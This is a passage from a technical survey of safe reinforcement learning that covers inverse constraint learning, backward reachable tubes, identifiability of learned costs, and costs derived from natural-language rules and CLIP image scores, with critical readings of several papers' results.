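*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying constraint inference with inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that for some classes of constraints it already does what inverse constraint learning is meant to do. In Kim and colleagues' game, a Lagrangian policy update maximises $J_R(\pi)-\lambda J_{\hat c}(\pi)$, so the policy depends on $\lambda$ and $\hat c$ only through their product $\lambda\hat c$. If the class of possible costs includes every positive multiple of each cost, the classifier can learn this product directly. The multiplier is then redundant, and the problem reduces to inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known. A network with unbounded non-negative outputs meets this condition, but Malik and colleagues' costs,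 which lie between 0 and 1, do not.

Hugessen and colleagues report that the simpler procedure matched or outperformed earlier methods on simulated robot tasks. This is a good reason to prefer it when designers want a safe policy for the demonstrated task.

The equivalence does not necessarily hold on other tasks. If a new task has the same hazards but ten times the reward, a penalty learned on the old task may be too small to deter violations. Ray and colleagues described this weakness of fixed penalties. With a separate cost and a budget, the multiplier can rise until the policy is safe again. Designers who hope to reuse a learned cost therefore still have a reason to keep it separate from the reward.

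Another option is to avoid inferring a cost. *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2025) maximises reward while limiting how far the agent's actions diverge from the expert's, with a Lagrange multiplier on the divergence. Two policies that act almost identically have almost the same expected cost, whatever the cost function is. But the algorithm measures the divergence only in states from the demonstrations, so it gives no direct guidance in other states.

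Their 2026 method, SafeQIL, tries to supply that guidance. A classifier estimates the probability $D(s)$ that a state comes from the demonstrations, and the agent learns from a blend of the task reward and a penalty for unfamiliar states:

$$D(s)\,r(s,a)+(1-D(s))\log D(s).$$

With a task reward of 1, a state with $D=0.9$ is worth 0.89 and one with $D=0.1$ is worth $-1.97$. SafeQIL also discourages the agent from valuing an unfamiliar state more highly than a similar state in the demonstrations. It has no budget and uses unfamiliarity in place of cost.

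Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. For each task, they recorded 40 demonstrations in which people steered the robot with a keyboard. The table gives mean reward and true cost over three runs. SAC is a standard algorithm without constraints, VICRL is a version of Malik and colleagues' method that estimates a distribution over constraints, and SAC-GAIL only imitates the demonstrations.

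| Task | SAC: reward / cost | VICRL: reward / cost | SAC-GAIL: reward / cost | SafeQIL: reward / cost | Human: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 27.5 / 49.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 | 7.2 / 44.8 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Point Circle | 58.8 / 392.2 | 26.3 / 5.5 | 11.9 / 34.0 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Car Button | 19.5 / 299.3 | −14.1 / 34.7 | 0.1 / 98.2 | −3.8 / 70.1 | 14.1 / 0 |
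| Car Push | 1.5 / 245.4 | −9.1 / 55.8 | 0.8 / 88.0 | −0.6 / 57.2 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL's cost was 30 to 92 per cent lower than that of unconstrained SAC, but its mean cost on all four tasks was still above 25, the limit that many benchmarks use. The human demonstrators had no violations. On the Button and Push tasks, no learned method with a cost below 100 earned more than a small fraction of the human reward. The effect of capping the values of unfamiliar states is hard to assess, because removing the cap lowered the mean cost on Point Goal from 34.2 to 29.0 but made the results vary much more between runs.

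VICRL had a higher cost than SAC on Point Goal, but VICRL builds on PPO, and unconstrained PPO had a cost of 57 to 61 on this task, so the learned constraint made almost no difference. On Point Circle, where the only constraints are boundaries, VICRL was the safest learned method by a wide margin.

The demonstrations may be part of the problem. On Point Goal, the human demonstrators earned less than half of SAC's reward. Some of that gap comes from avoiding every hazard, but some may come from slow keyboard control. A method that assumes a near-optimal expert will treat slowness as evidence of a constraint, and the two causes can't be distinguished from the demonstrations alone.

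## What demonstrations can and cannot reveal about a constraint

Suppose the demonstrators earn as much reward as safety allows, and the designers know the reward and have unlimited recordings. Slow keyboard control is then no longer a problem, but the recordings still fit more than one constraint. For example, a driver who never hits a wall also never gets into a position where hitting it is unavoidable, so the designers can't tell from the recordings which of the two the driver was trying to avoid.

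Control theorists distinguish the *failure set*, the states in which a violation has already happened, from the *backward reachable tube*, which also contains the states from which the system can no longer avoid the failure set under given dynamics. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube. Unlike the failure set, which depends only on what the designers want to prevent, the tube also depends on the system's dynamics.

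### A car and a wall

Take a car driving straight towards a wall at speed $v$, with brakes that slow it by $b$ metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, it needs $v^2/2b$ metres to stop. If $x$ is its distance from the wall, the car is in the tube when

$$x<\frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

With $b=8$, the car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. With $b=4$, it needs 50. The wall is in the same place for both cars, but the tube of the car with weaker brakes is twice as long at every speed.

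Qadri and colleagues' key lemma compares an expert who must avoid the failure set with one who must avoid the whole tube. The first expert never enters the tube, because a crash would follow, so forbidding the tube rules out none of that expert's policies. The second never enters the failure set, which is part of the tube. Both experts can therefore choose from the same policies, so the same policies are best under any reward. Since the demonstrations come only from these best policies, no number of them is enough to determine which of the two constraints the expert followed. The same reasoning covers any set that contains the failure set and lies inside the tube.

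The lemma needs two qualifications. The paper's definition of the tube includes a state if the worst possible disturbance, such as wind, would cause a failure, so an expert could pass through that state unharmed in milder wind. A recording can also end before a failure happens. A car that crosses the finish line at 20 metres per second, 10 metres from the wall, is in the tube when the episode ends.

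### Why the algorithm picks the tube

The lemma leaves many constraints that fit the demonstrations equally well. The paper's main theorem shows that inverse constraint learning settles on the largest of them. It considers the first round of Kim and colleagues' game, before the learner has any cost to avoid. The best classifier then assigns the cost

$$\hat c(s)=\log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_E(s)},$$

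where each $\rho$ is the occupancy of a state. A state that takes up 2 per cent of the learner's time and 4 per cent of the expert's has a cost of $-0.69$. A state that the learner visits and the expert never does has an infinite cost. This applies to the whole tube. If the expert sometimes visits every other state, it applies to nothing else.

This works only if the algorithm finds the exact best policy and classifier, and the classifier can represent any function of the state. Both the learner and the expert must also receive an entropy bonus, an extra reward for acting randomly, which gives them some chance of visiting every state their constraints allow.

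Real experts don't visit every safe state, and the classifier gives the ones they miss an infinite cost. The learned set therefore contains the backward reachable tube (the states from which failure is unavoidable) plus the safe states missing from the demonstrations. Kim and colleagues reduce the number of missing states by using demonstrations of several tasks, and Qadri and colleagues note that the theorem still holds if all the tasks share the same dynamics and constraint. Even then, the learned set matches the tube only if the experts can reach every safe state from their starting points. If a car could enter a safe yard only by driving through an obstacle, the demonstrations could not distinguish the yard from the tube.

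The researchers tested the theorem on a simulated car with a circular obstacle. The car has a nominal forward speed of 0.6, and a disturbance can push it along each axis at up to 0.6. An agile version can change its speed by up to 1.5 and a less agile one by up to 0.7, with the same limits on their turning rates. If the agile car faces the obstacle, it can reverse at 0.9, which is fast enough to back away against the strongest push. The less agile car can reverse at only 0.1, so the strongest push still carries it forward at 0.5, and it has to turn away in time.

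For each car, Qadri and colleagues collected about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals, and ran five rounds of Kim and colleagues' algorithm. They also computed the true tubes with a standard solver that was given the obstacle's location. In the plots, each car's learned constraint resembles that car's tube. Qadri and colleagues attribute the errors in the learned constraints to the limited number of tasks, since each task requires training a separate policy. The numerical evidence is less clear, because they describe the accuracy scores in a caption as a comparison with the failure set, but cite them in the text as evidence of a match with the tube.

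They also suggest that the distinction had attracted little attention because earlier experiments often used agile robots. These robots can stop or turn almost at once, so their tubes are nearly the same as their failure sets.

### Moving the constraint to another car

A constraint learned from cars with weak brakes is too strict for a car with strong ones. At 20 metres per second, the car with strong brakes has to stay at least 50 metres from the wall, although it could stop in 25. Qadri and colleagues assume that at least one policy can satisfy the transferred constraint, but this is sometimes false. If this car starts 30 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, it can stop safely, but no policy can satisfy the learned constraint because the starting state already violates it.

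A constraint learned from cars with strong brakes allows a car with weak brakes to drive at 20 metres per second when it is 40 metres from the wall and can no longer stop in time. A policy is still safe if it satisfies the constraint throughout the trajectory. Even full braking from 40 metres would take the car into the forbidden region, which begins 10 metres from the wall, so a policy that looks ahead starts braking at 50 metres.

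Qadri and colleagues claim that a constraint learned from a moderately agile system would make a less agile one avoid states from which it could stay safe. This doesn't follow from their assumption that the more agile system's tube lies inside the less agile one's. Under that assumption, the transferred constraint contains the failure set and lies inside the less agile system's tube, so by the lemma's reasoning it rules out no safe policy.

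The transferred constraint becomes dangerous when a controller uses it only as a last-moment check. A *safety filter* lets the policy act freely and takes over at the edge of the forbidden region. If the car has weak brakes, a filter designed for strong ones would start braking 25 metres from the wall, and the car would hit the wall at about 14 metres per second. Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) used such a filter to generate demonstrations in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*. They noted that intervening only at the edge of the tube leaves the optimal trajectory unchanged, but they had computed the tube for the same system they were controlling.

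The vehicle used to learn the cost function may also have been unable to reach some hazards. A wheeled robot cannot get to the top of a staircase, with or without a constraint, so the classifier has no data there. If designers reuse the cost function for a legged robot, the cost it assigns on the stairs is a guess.

Ray and colleagues' conjecture that costs transfer better than rewards applies less well to costs learned from demonstrations, because these reflect the demonstrator's stopping distance as well as the collisions to be avoided. A safety label on a single step can mark the collision itself, which may help explain why RLSF's learned cost transferred from the Point robot to Doggo.

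On the original vehicle, however, the tube may be more useful than the failure set. If the true cost stays at zero until a collision, a cost on the tube gives the agent an earlier signal. Qadri and colleagues expect this to speed up policy search by leaving the agent fewer policies to consider, but they did not test it. They compare the tube to a value function, which makes a good policy easier to find than a reward function does but is harder to transfer. A safety filter for the same vehicle also needs the tube. Yang and Sibai use inverse constraint learning to train a control barrier function, which such a filter can use to determine which actions to block.

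Qadri and colleagues suggest recovering the failure set by learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all the constraints forbid. For cars that differ only in their brakes, the result is the tube of the car with the best brakes. Combining the constraints learned from a car that brakes well and one that turns sharply could bring the result closer to the failure set.

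### Rewards and costs that explain the same expert

The tube is one example of a wider *identifiability* problem, which is that different rewards and costs can explain the same behaviour. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the mirror image of constraint learning, where the designers know the costs and budgets and have to infer the reward. For an expert with an entropy bonus, they find that the possible rewards are exactly those of the form

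$$r(s,a)=\beta\log\pi_E(a\mid s)+\eta(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\eta(s')]+\sum_i w_i\,c_i(s,a).$$

Here $\beta$ is the weight of the bonus, $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ is any function of the state. Each weight $w_i$ is nonnegative, and can be positive only if the expert uses the whole budget for cost $c_i$.

The last term appears in one of their examples, with a single state and two actions. The first action has a reward of 0 and the second a reward of 2, and the constraint limits the second to 75 per cent of choices. With $\beta=1$, an expert without the constraint would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time, so the constrained expert chooses it exactly 75 per cent of the time. Any reward above about 1.10 for the second action would lead to the same behaviour, so even an observer who knows the limit can't tell whether the reward is 2 or 20.

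The designers can use the same calculation to infer a cost from a known reward. If they know that the second action earns 2, they can infer that the expert acts as though it carried a penalty of 0.90. This penalty is the product of the multiplier and the cost, so different costs can fit the same demonstrations. A cost of 1 with a multiplier of 0.90 and a budget of 0.75 fits as well as a cost of 10 with a multiplier of 0.09 and a budget of 7.5. If the limit were 90 per cent, the expert would choose the second action 88 per cent of the time with or without the limit, so the demonstrations would contain no evidence of the constraint.

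The terms with $\eta$ are called *potential shaping*. They change the timing of the agent's reward but not which policy is best. Costs can be shaped in the same way. For example, the car could incur a cost of 1 on entering the tube instead of on hitting the wall. (This corresponds to $\eta=-1$ inside the tube before the crash and 0 elsewhere.) Without discounting, the total cost of each episode is unchanged, because every car that enters the tube crashes. After a brake upgrade, some cars that enter the old tube stop in time but still incur the cost.

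Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of this for rewards. Under their assumptions, the inferred reward gives the right behaviour for all nearby dynamics and every budget only if it equals the true reward up to a constant. If nothing restricts the possible rewards and there is more than one state, demonstrations from one expert can't identify the reward that precisely. For a learned cost, even a constant error would matter, unless the designers also adjusted the budget.

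Restricting the class of functions can remove the ambiguity. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a condition under which the demonstrations determine the reward exactly. Roughly, no two rewards in the class may differ only by a combination of potential shaping and the known costs. They tested this on a grid of 36 cells with two constraints, using the expert's exact occupancy instead of a limited sample of demonstrations. They then lifted the constraints and measured how far the new policy fell short of the best one. The shortfall was practically zero when only the 20 edge cells could have a reward, and 0.0017 when any cell could.

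Inferring a reward for any cell while ignoring the constraints, as ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would, produced a shortfall of 0.01 under the original constraints but 0.59 without them. A good match to the expert on the original task therefore did not guarantee that the reward would transfer.

For the braking car, a suitable restriction is to make the learned cost depend only on distance from the wall. Experts sometimes creep to within a metre of the wall, so the classifier can't put a high cost on that distance without penalising them, and it can put a high cost only on the wall itself. Qadri and colleagues similarly suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. But if the true requirement includes a speed limit near the wall, a cost based only on distance can't express it. Designers have to decide which features to leave out before they know the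 true cost, and checking Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's condition requires knowing both the dynamics and the costs.

*Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) splits what is learned from demonstrations into a task reward and a leftover constraint that should apply to any task, so that a robot can use the constraint with objects that move differently from the one demonstrated. The identifiability results suggest that this split depends largely on the method's assumptions, because many pairs of reward and constraint could fit the expert's behaviour.

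### How much data the inference needs

Even with a restricted class, a constraint becomes visible only if someone without it would probably have broken it. Stocking and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which there is one candidate region. Let $p$ be the prior probability that the region is forbidden and $\Phi$ the chance that an unconstrained demonstrator would enter it in one demonstration. If $N$ demonstrations all avoid the region, the probability that it is forbidden is

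$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)(1-\Phi)^N}.$$

(The minus sign in the paper's denominator appears to be a slip.) With $p=0.5$, nine demonstrations raise the probability to 96 per cent if $\Phi=0.3$, but to only 52 per cent if $\Phi=0.01$.

In Stocking and colleagues' own test, a pendulum had to reach a target while avoiding a forbidden combination of angle and speed. They knew the dynamics and had divided the possible combinations into 100 equal cells. After nine demonstrations, the true cell was usually among the five most likely. Nine were enough partly because the candidates did not include a whole tube.

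General guarantees require far more data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the number of demonstrations needed to infer a reward when the costs are known. With 20 features between $-1$ and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, their bound is about 21,400 trajectories of roughly 440 steps each to come within 0.1 of the expert's performance with 95 per cent confidence. This bound applies to the original task and doesn't guarantee that the reward will transfer.

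Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the whole set of cost functions that could explain the demonstrations instead of choosing one. By the same reasoning as in Zhang and colleagues' proof, any more rewarding action that the expert never takes must have a higher expected cost. They don't treat other untaken actions as violations. They also assume either that the budget is zero or that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. An expert who mixes a high-cost action with a low-cost one reveals only their average cost.

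With $S$ states, $A$ actions and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$, their first algorithm, BEAR, needs a number of samples of at most about

$$\frac{\sigma^2SA}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

The factor $\sigma$ is itself roughly proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. Raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the bound by about a million, if nothing else changes. A smaller minimum non-zero difference in reward between an action and the expert's behaviour also increases the bound, because the learner then needs more precise estimates to tell whether the expert gave up any reward.

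This bound holds only if the designers know the reward, the agent explores the environment, and the expert shows what to do in each state the agent visits. A fixed set of recordings does not meet these conditions. BEAR sends the agent wherever the estimated cost is most uncertain, which can include unsafe states, so it should be run in a simulator. A second algorithm, PCSE, explores only with policies that might be optimal. In tests on four small grids, it needed fewer samples than the other five exploration strategies.

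The final estimates still missed some forbidden cells on two of the grids. Visiting those cells would not have earned the expert more reward, so forbidding them did not affect the expert's behaviour. On another task, the best route might go through them.

*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines what designers gain from inferring a separate cost, compared with Hugessen and colleagues' simpler approach of learning a single correction to the reward. When the learner can sample any state and action directly, the upper bound on the data needed is larger for a separate cost by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, or 10,000 at a discount factor of 0.99. Because both bounds are upper bounds, the gap between them doesn't prove that learning a separate cost takes that much more data.

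The extra data may be worth collecting if the designers want to reuse the learned cost in a new environment. Yue and colleagues' 2025 paper proves that a change in the reward or the dynamics can cancel out a reward correction and make the new policy unsafe. A transferred cost keeps the policy safe where the critical regions of the two environments overlap. The paper also gives a condition under which the policy stays close to optimal in the new environment, but the condition limits how much the two environments may differ.

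## Costs from written rules and pretrained models

Designers have to infer from demonstrations what the expert was avoiding, when often someone could state it directly. A rule such as "Do not touch the lava" takes seconds to write and applies to both legged and wheeled robots. But PPO-Lagrangian needs a numerical cost at every step, so the system must detect from the agent's observations whether it is touching lava. Traditionally, a programmer writes a separate check for each rule. *Pretrained models*, which other developers have trained on large collections of text or images, could do some of this work.

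### Comparing a rule with a description

Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, treat the problem as a comparison between two short texts. At the start of each episode the agent receives a rule, which may be wordy or indirect. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, condenses it to the thing it prohibits. At each step, a program called a descriptor fills in a template to describe the agent's situation. A smaller language model then converts both texts into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. With $h_c$ for the condensed rule and $h_o$ for the description, the learned cost is

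$$\hat c=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\cos(h_c,h_o)>T\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. In a grid world with tiles of lava, water and grass, Lou and colleagues set the threshold $T$ to 0.4. If "no lava" had a cosine of 0.7 with a description of standing on lava and 0.2 with one of standing on grass, only the step on lava would have a cost.

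This works because a prohibition and a description of its violation mention the same thing. An instruction such as "Stay on the path" would have the opposite effect, because the description closest to it is one in which the agent obeys. The language model would first have to rewrite the instruction as a prohibition.

Lou and colleagues fine-tuned the embedding model on pairs of rules, pushing the similarity towards 1 if both rules forbade the same thing and towards 0 otherwise. This raised the model's *recall*, the share of true violations that it marked, from 86.6 to 98.0 per cent. Its *precision*, the share of marked steps that were true violations, rose from 87.4 to 89.8 per cent. For every 100 true violations, the tuned model marks 98 plus about 11 safe steps, and the untuned model marks 87 plus about 12 safe steps. The untuned model's total of 99 is almost exactly right, so it would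 move the Lagrange multiplier correctly, but it misses 13 violations, compared with 2 for the tuned model.

According to Lou and colleagues, policies trained on the predicted cost were about as safe as policies trained on the true cost, and on some tasks safer. They suspect that false alarms on risky but permitted moves made those policies more careful. On a layout where lava surrounds a single winding path, the policy broke its rule 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 times without the condensing step. When the researchers replaced the pretrained embedding model with a small recurrent network, the cost predictions were so poor that training collapsed. The same small network worked well when the true cost was available and the network was used only to encode the applicable rule for the policy, so the pretrained knowledge was needed to predict the cost, not to inform the policy of the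 rule.

Lou and colleagues stress that their method never uses the true cost, but its descriptor has to report which hazard the agent has met, which is most of what a cost function would do. The language models match the many ways of wording a rule to the few hazards in the simulator. Outside a simulator, an image-captioning model would have to write the descriptions, and its mistakes would cause errors in the learned cost.

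### Rules about the order of events

The cost under a rule such as "do not touch the lava after crossing water" depends on earlier steps as well as the current one. Standing on lava breaks this rule only if the agent has already been in the water, so the same state and action can have a cost of 0 in one episode and 1 in another.

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, handle such rules with a Trajectory-level Textual Constraints Translator (TTCT). For training data, they recorded the trajectories of a random policy and used a descriptor to analyse each one and generate rules it broke from templates. Each rule was paired with the trajectory that broke it, cut off at the first violation. The data included more than 200 rules of four kinds. Some limit how often the agent may touch something, some forbid a sequence of events, and some require a minimum distance from an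 object. The rest involve arithmetic. For example, the agent might start with 20 health points, lose 3 on lava and 2 on grass, and have to stay alive.

One network encodes the trajectory up to step $t$ as an embedding $H_t$, and a pretrained language model, BERT, encodes the rule as an embedding $L$. Training makes the final embedding of each trajectory similar to the rules that the trajectory breaks and dissimilar to the other rules in the batch. A second loss compares steps within the trajectory, so that the last step, where the violation happens, matches the rule better than any earlier step does. If the agent crosses grass, then water, then bare floor, and then steps on lava, the embedding should stay far from our rule until the agent reaches the lava. If the agent touches the lava before the water, the embedding should stay far from the rule throughout.

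The learned cost then has two parts:

$$\hat c_t=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }\mathrm{sim}(H_t,L)\ge\beta\\\sigma\big(F(e_tH_t,L)\big)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $e_t$ is the similarity mapped to the range from 0 to 1, and $F$ is a small network. The first line marks violations. The second adds a cost to earlier steps that bring a violation closer, such as entering the water.

On test data, TTCT had a recall of 98.2 per cent and a precision of 80.8 per cent, so about one alarm in five was false. Dong and colleagues also report an *AUC* of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen non-violation 98 per cent of the time. They assigned pairs to the training and test sets at random without keeping the rules separate. The test trajectories were new, but many of the sentences probably were not, so these figures are weak evidence of how well TTCT handles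 unfamiliar wordings.

### A translated cost that beat the true one

Dong and colleagues used TTCT's cost to train policies with PPO-Lagrangian and two other constrained algorithms, on a grid world and on a version of Safety Gymnasium's Goal task. An episode ended as soon as the agent broke its rule. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a violation. Agents trained with unconstrained PPO broke the rule in 88 per cent of episodes on the grid and 32 per cent on the Goal task.

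| Task and algorithm | True cost | TTCT | TTCT without early costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, PPO-Lagrangian | 61 | 28 | 56 |
| Grid, PID-Lagrangian | 40 | 28 | 52 |
| Grid, FOCOPS | 58 | 48 | 43 |
| Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 26 | 19 | 35 |
| Goal, PID-Lagrangian | 35 | 11 | 29 |
| Goal, FOCOPS | 41 | 10 | 23 |

In all six comparisons, policies trained with TTCT broke fewer rules than policies trained on the true cost, and they earned about as much reward or more. This is probably because TTCT also assigns costs to earlier steps, while the true cost in these tasks is given only once, at the end of the episode. TTCT can't recognise violations better than the program that defines them. When the researchers removed the early costs (last column), violations rose in five of the six cases, and in the sixth the reward fell by half. A hand-written cost that also penalised earlier steps, for example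 by adding a cost for each lost health point, might have worked as well as TTCT.

Even with TTCT, between 10 and 48 per cent of episodes ended in a violation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't eliminate violations.

It is also unclear why the early costs should fall on the right steps. TTCT trains them to add up to a predicted total $\hat C$ for the rule, by minimising

$$\Big(\sum_{t<T}\hat c_t-\hat C\Big)^2,$$

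where $T$ is now the step of the violation. But $\hat C$ is itself the output of a network that trains on the same loss, and no outside label fixes it. The loss would be practically zero if both sides shrank towards zero, or if $\hat C$ were 0.5 and every earlier step had an equal share. As with the redistributed costs of halted episodes, a matching total doesn't show that the dangerous steps carry the cost.

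In the three examples that Dong and colleagues plot, the costs look sensible. When lava does more damage than grass, it gets a higher cost. When a rule allows eight touches of lava, the eighth has the highest cost of any step before the violation. The weighting by similarity probably helps, since it makes $\hat c_t$ depend on how close the trajectory has come to breaking the rule. But an episode that never breaks its rule also collects some early cost, so the total is no longer a count of violations, and a budget stated as a violation rate loses its meaning.

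The policy's actions, too, have to depend on whether the agent has already crossed the water, so Dong and colleagues give the policy a running embedding of the trajectory, much as Low and colleagues give theirs a running summary. Dong and colleagues also used a TTCT trained on the grid, without retraining it, in a new layout with a wall of lava and one gap. The policy trained with it had a violation rate comparable to that of a policy trained on the true cost.

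### Scoring camera images against captions

Both methods rely on a program that tracks what the agent has touched. A *vision-language model* might make this program unnecessary, because it can compare a camera image directly with a sentence. The best-known example, CLIP, has one encoder for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. Researchers usually keep CLIP *frozen*, meaning they don't train it further on their own task.

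In June 2026, Tetteh and Fleming, in *Seeing Before Colliding*, proposed using CLIP to warn PPO-Lagrangian of collisions before they happen. Their main test was FormulaOne, the racing task in Safety Gymnasium. They wrote four captions describing danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier", and four describing safe driving. Let $s_-$ and $s_+$ be an image's average similarity to the two groups. The danger score is $(s_-+1)/2$ and the safe score is $(s_++1)/2$, so both lie between 0 and 1. A third number, the confidence, reflects how far apart the two averages are:

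$$\kappa=\big|2\sigma\big(100(s_+-s_-)\big)-1\big|.$$

A difference of 0.02 gives a confidence of 0.76, and no difference gives 0.

The method multiplies the safe score by the confidence and a small weight, then adds the result to the reward at each step. It also uses the average danger score to update the Lagrange multiplier. The constraint still includes the simulator's own cost throughout, so CLIP supplements a cost oracle rather than replacing it. The experiments can therefore show whether CLIP's scores add useful information, but not whether they could keep a policy safe on their own.

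The June paper shows one drive in which the danger score rose several steps before a collision. On the hardest FormulaOne track, the full method had a mean return of 31.8 at a cost of 22.5, within the budget of 25. The constrained baselines without CLIP had almost no return. On MetaDrive's middle setting, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget, which Tetteh and Fleming call catastrophes, fell from 41 to 26 per cent.

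In September, Tetteh and Fleming revised most of these claims. The return of 31.8 had included the CLIP bonus, and without the bonus the policies earned 0.06. The MetaDrive scenarios they had believed were new to the policies came from the training pool. Their new comparison included Bullet, a task in another simulator where a car has to reach a goal. It gave the following catastrophe rates.

| Setting (runs per method) | PPO-Lagrangian | With CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
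|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy (3) | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium (5) | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard (10) | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet (6) | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

The pattern is almost the reverse of the one in June, when Medium improved and Hard did not. Chance in training may explain part of this. When Tetteh and Fleming trained a second set of policies with the same configuration, the catastrophe rates differed from those of the first set by 7 to 8 points. Some of the improvement on Hard may also come from cars that hardly drive. With CLIP, 28.6 per cent of the Hard episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2 per cent for plain PPO-Lagrangian.

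The September paper tests whether the danger score gives advance warning of contacts on the hardest FormulaOne track. For every step without a contact, it checks whether one followed within a given number of steps, from 1 to 40. A useful score should be higher before a contact than at other times, which would give an AUC above 0.5. Across the CLIP scores, time windows and policies tested, all 96 AUCs were between 0.149 and 0.497, so the danger score was typically lower before a contact. Counting the steps since the start of the episode gave an AUC of 0.51 to 0.61. A warning also could not have reached the policy through the multiplier, because the averaged danger score barely changed the multiplier.

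### What the image score responds to

A danger score with an AUC far below 0.5 still contains information about collisions, because it regularly falls before them when it should rise. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, October 2026) investigates where this information comes from.

They used three FormulaOne policies that had never received the score and so couldn't have learned to influence it. In 180 episodes they found 130 contacts that came after at least 20 steps without contact. About 20 steps before these contacts, the confidence fell by 0.16 relative to other moments in the same episode, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations, and it stayed low until the contact. The fall was still between 0.13 and 0.15 when they compared only moments with obstacles at a similar distance and in a similar direction, so an obstacle coming closer doesn't explain it.

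Tetteh and Fleming propose another explanation. All eight captions describe a car, usually a racing car, and half of them mention the track or the racing line. A car about to hit something has often begun to turn away from the track, so its camera image looks less like the scene in the captions, whether or not the barrier is in view.

The distance to the nearest obstacle supports this. The fall was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest obstacle was far away, but only 0.34 when it was near, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A detector of hazards should show the opposite pattern. (The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two groups.)

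They also rescored the same images with different captions. With the original safe captions, the average similarity fell by 0.53 standard deviations before contact. With negated captions, such as one stating that the car is *not* driving safely, it fell by 0.51. With nonsense captions, such as "the racecar is made of cheese", it fell by 0.36, although the interval just includes zero. Only captions about unrelated scenes, such as a bowl of fruit, reversed the effect. What a caption claimed about the scene therefore hardly affected CLIP's similarity, as long as the caption described the same scene.

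Finally, they ignored whether each caption described safety or danger and measured each image's similarity to the average of all eight captions. Over nine policies, the drop in this score was 73 per cent as large as the drop in $s_+-s_-$. They conclude that the safety score mainly measures how closely an image resembles the scene common to all the captions.

This evidence bears less directly on the difference itself than it seems to. Tetteh and Fleming prove that subtracting one group's average from the other's cancels whatever all eight captions have in common, so the shared part can't make the difference fall. The 73 per cent shows that resemblance to the shared scene falls at the same time, so a fall before contact doesn't require any contrast between safe and dangerous captions. The contrast still has some effect. Of the 70 ways to divide the captions into two groups of four, the original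 division gave the third-largest fall, and the two that gave larger falls mixed safe and dangerous captions.

The results also depend on the encoder. In the small version of CLIP used for most of these tests, a dangerous caption is on average as similar to a safe one as two safe captions are to each other, with a cosine of 0.883 in both cases, so the two averages can hardly differ. A larger version of CLIP separates the captions better, and its danger score did rise before contact, by 0.84 standard deviations. The score from Qwen2-VL-7B, a model that answers yes or no when asked whether an image shows what a caption describes, also rose, though less consistently. Tetteh and Fleming did not repeat the tests with reworded captions and obstacle distances on either model, so a better model may still detect the hazard.

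No camera position was reliably best. In images of the same moments from four cameras, the score fell clearly only from the driver's seat in FormulaOne, only from above in the Point Goal task, and from three of the four cameras in Car Button. In MetaDrive's standard top-down view, the score showed no detectable change before the 416 contacts. Designers would have to test the score again for each environment and camera.

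The lower catastrophe rate on MetaDrive Hard still needs an explanation. The October paper compares four ways of training on that setting. The catastrophe rate was 28.1 per cent without CLIP, 19.2 per cent with the usual confidence, 17.6 per cent with confidence fixed at 0.85 for every image, and 21.0 per cent with confidence values replayed from a different episode. The fixed confidence did significantly better than no CLIP ($p=0.036$), but the experiment was too small to measure the improvement precisely.

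Tetteh and Fleming infer that the gain can arise without visual information that changes from image to image. But if the bonus had the same form as in September, it still contained the safe score, which depends on the image. The experiment shows that the policy doesn't need a meaningful *confidence*. To find out whether it needs the images at all, they would have to hold the whole bonus constant.

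### A cost learned from simulated collisions

Unlike these CLIP papers, *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a pretrained model on examples of collisions. It improves a *vision-language-action model*, a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. To avoid damaging anything, the policy practises inside a *world model*, a video generator that predicts what the camera would show after each movement.

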